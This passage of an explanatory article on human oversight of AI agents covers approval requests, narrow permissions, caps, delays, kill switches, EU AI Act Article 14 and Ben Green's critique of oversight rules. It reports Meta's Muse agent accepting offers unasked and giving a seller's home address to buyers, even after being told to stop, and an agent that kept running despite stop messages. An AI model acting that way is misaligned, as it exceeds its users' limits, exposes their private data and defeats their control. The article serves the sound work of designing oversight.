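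As with Lobstar Wilde's transfer, these facts have to come from the system that will carry out the action, not from the agent. If a fact is missing, the request should clearly mark it as missing, or the system should block the request. The agent's reason for the action can also be useful, but it should appear below the facts, where it is less likely to persuade someone who has not read them yet.

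A request that covers many items is harder to present. Yue's agent used searches to work through her inbox, and one command was meant to remove everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. A useful request would have given the number of messages, the oldest and newest dates and a few examples, with the full list one click away. The program should also save the list at the moment of approval, because running the search again later might find messages that Yue had never agreed to delete.

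An approval request for a message or an article is adequate only if it shows the full text and the recipient or place of publication. A summary such as "reply to the buyer about pickup" would not show the approver that the reply includes a street address.

### "Always allow" in Meta's Muse

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, has the kind of technical gate that Yue lacked. A separate program, Sentinel, runs alongside the agent. According to PPC Land, Meta claims that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. But such a gate enforces whatever permissions it is given, even ones that are too broad.

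Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Muse agreed on a price for a keyboard with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. The buyer came that evening with his wife and daughter, and when he wrote that he had arrived, Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" The buyer gave up after 20 minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Robb didn't learn about the sale until later.

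Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, reports that Robb had listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars and that the agent accepted 10. Mint gives the offer as $600, which does not fit that listing, although it also mentions an error in a displayed price. At either price, the more serious harm was that a stranger had Robb's address, and nobody could undo that disclosure.

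Robb first said that he had not approved any of this. After going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had given him the option to allow its messages once or always, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the permission let Muse send replies from a template that included the pickup address he had entered. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules but promised to explain the permission more clearly.

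Both sides have a point. Robb did choose the broader option, but he had reason to think that answering messages and selling something were different decisions. To the software, answering a question, accepting an offer and revealing an address may all have been the same action, which was sending a message. The effects were very different, and a good permission separates them:

| | What "Allow Always" covered | A narrower permission (invented) |
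|---|---|---|
| Messages | All replies to Marketplace buyers | Replies about condition and availability |
| Price | Muse accepted an offer without asking | Ask before accepting any offer |
| Address | Included in the replies | Ask before giving it to each buyer |
| Duration | Indefinite | Until the item sells, or 14 days |

If a typical sale took 20 messages, Robb would have had to answer two requests instead of 20. Software could enforce the address rule by searching each outgoing message for the address. Recognising an accepted offer in ordinary conversation is harder, so ideally Marketplace would handle offers through a separate button that the agent could not press.

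Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He says it gave the address to five of them. In another sale, Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). A program outside the model could have checked both the address and the minimum price.

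Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes somewhat tighter rules. Users must approve each purchase individually. For other tasks, they can choose whether Muse may proceed without asking and how long that permission lasts, and they can see a record of every permission they have given. An expiry date would limit the damage from a forgotten permission, but it would not have helped Robb, who put Muse in charge and had a buyer arrive within a day.

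### Controls for actions that cannot wait

A person can't review an order that loses its value in a second, or 50,000 changes in a night. In such cases, the owner has to set limits beforehand on what the system can do.

Caps are the simplest way to do this. If the shop's refunds average $30 and total $2,000 on its busiest day, it might cap each refund at $200 and the daily total at $3,000. A fault that starts on Friday evening can then cost at most $9,000 by Monday evening, even if nobody notices it. The shop can calculate that limit without knowing what the fault will be.

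Huang and Zhou recommend nesting several limits, so that each contains what the one inside it misses. An agent might run in an isolated part of a computer, see only certain files, reach only certain websites, send a limited number of commands a minute and spend a limited amount of money. Tighter limits also make the agent less useful, so Huang and Zhou describe the designer's problem as finding the tightest set that still lets the agent do its job.

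A delay gives people time to notice a mistake only if they are at work during it. If a 48-hour delay on a deletion starts at six on Friday evening, it ends at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A delay of two working days would last until Tuesday evening. The system should also tell someone when the delay starts, preferably a person who uses the data.

Second approvers are best kept for rare, very large actions, such as raising a cap or deleting a production database. The two approvers need to work from different information, because if both read the same request and it contains a wrong total, they will probably make the same mistake. One could read the request while the other, without seeing it, writes down what the action is supposed to achieve.

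A staged release suits a change that affects many people in the same way, because the first few cases provide evidence about the rest. It can't protect against a mistake in a single irreversible action, such as making a public statement or transferring a company's entire balance. An online shop can try a new checkout page on 5 percent of its customers, but it can't safely test the deletion of its only database on a small portion, because that data would be lost.

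Yue's experience shows how a kill switch can fail. The three messages she sent between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop the agent went into the same conversation that had already lost her first instruction. A kill switch should act on the program or its credentials, work without the agent's cooperation, and be usable from a phone.

Stopping an agent may not stop other things it has already started. A trading agent may have open orders, and a software agent may have launched programs that keep running without it. The owner should decide what a safe stop means for each system and practise it, since cutting off an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish. If the harm grows faster than a person can react, an automatic trigger, such as a maximum loss, has to stop the agent.

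### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
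- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of these abilities describe a person on the loop. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A bank could satisfy it with a credit-scoring system that issues decisions by itself while trained staff monitor the decisions and can override them. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law exempts some uses by police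 and border authorities.

The list sets demanding requirements for what an overseer must be able to do but covers little about whether they succeed. For example, it requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still have it. A company could meet this requirement with a training course and never test whether its staff catch errors.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for most uses and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

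Article 14 will still not cover most trading, publishing and deployment systems after those dates. The Act classifies a system by its intended use, and its list of high-risk uses concentrates on decisions about individuals and on physical safety. The list includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. It does not include buying shares, writing news or releasing software, regardless of how much money or how many readers are involved.

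There are exceptions. A system intended to influence how people vote is high-risk, which could cover some automated political messages but not ordinary election reporting. An AI system used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure is also high-risk, and this might include an agent that protects a major data centre from failure. A general assistant like Muse would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that an employer used to screen job applicants would be.

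### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that such policies can do harm. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that officials can overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green cites evidence that people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and may overrule it when it is right. Green argues that these policies, which depend on human judgement, therefore offer less protection than intended. They also make flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes much of the blame, although the agency and the developer made the more important choices.

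Meta's first response to Robb resembles the pattern Green describes. A Meta executive wrote that earlier investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Even if that was true of Robb's case, his click did not make the permission clear or the design safe. However, Muse is a consumer product, while Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by choosing another supplier.

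He proposes relying on institutions rather than individuals for oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

One reply is that imperfect oversight is still worth having. If an agent would cause $100,000 of damage a year and reviewers prevent 60 percent of it, they save $60,000. Green's objection applies if the company would never have used the agent without the reassurance of a human reviewer, because the approval step then helped cause the remaining $40,000 of damage. It is rarely clear whether the company would have used the agent anyway, so an approval step is easier to defend when it is added to a system already in use than when it is offered as the reason for launching one.

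Other researchers accept much of the evidence but want to improve oversight rather than rely on it less. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) suggests designing the rules on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, share them with others and answer to someone outside. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions.

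These conditions show why some approval steps are weaker than they look. Citigroup's trader could have stopped the order, and the correct total was on the screen, but the trader wasn't paying enough attention to act on it. Someone reviewing a deletion like the one at PocketOS might have paid close attention and still lacked the facts needed to judge it. Better design can supply missing facts more easily than it can correct inattention.

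Private companies could adopt Green's demand for evidence more readily than the rest of his proposal. Before relying on an approval step, a company could plant errors among real requests and count how many its reviewers reject. If they caught only one in five, the company would need a cap, a delay or a less powerful agent.
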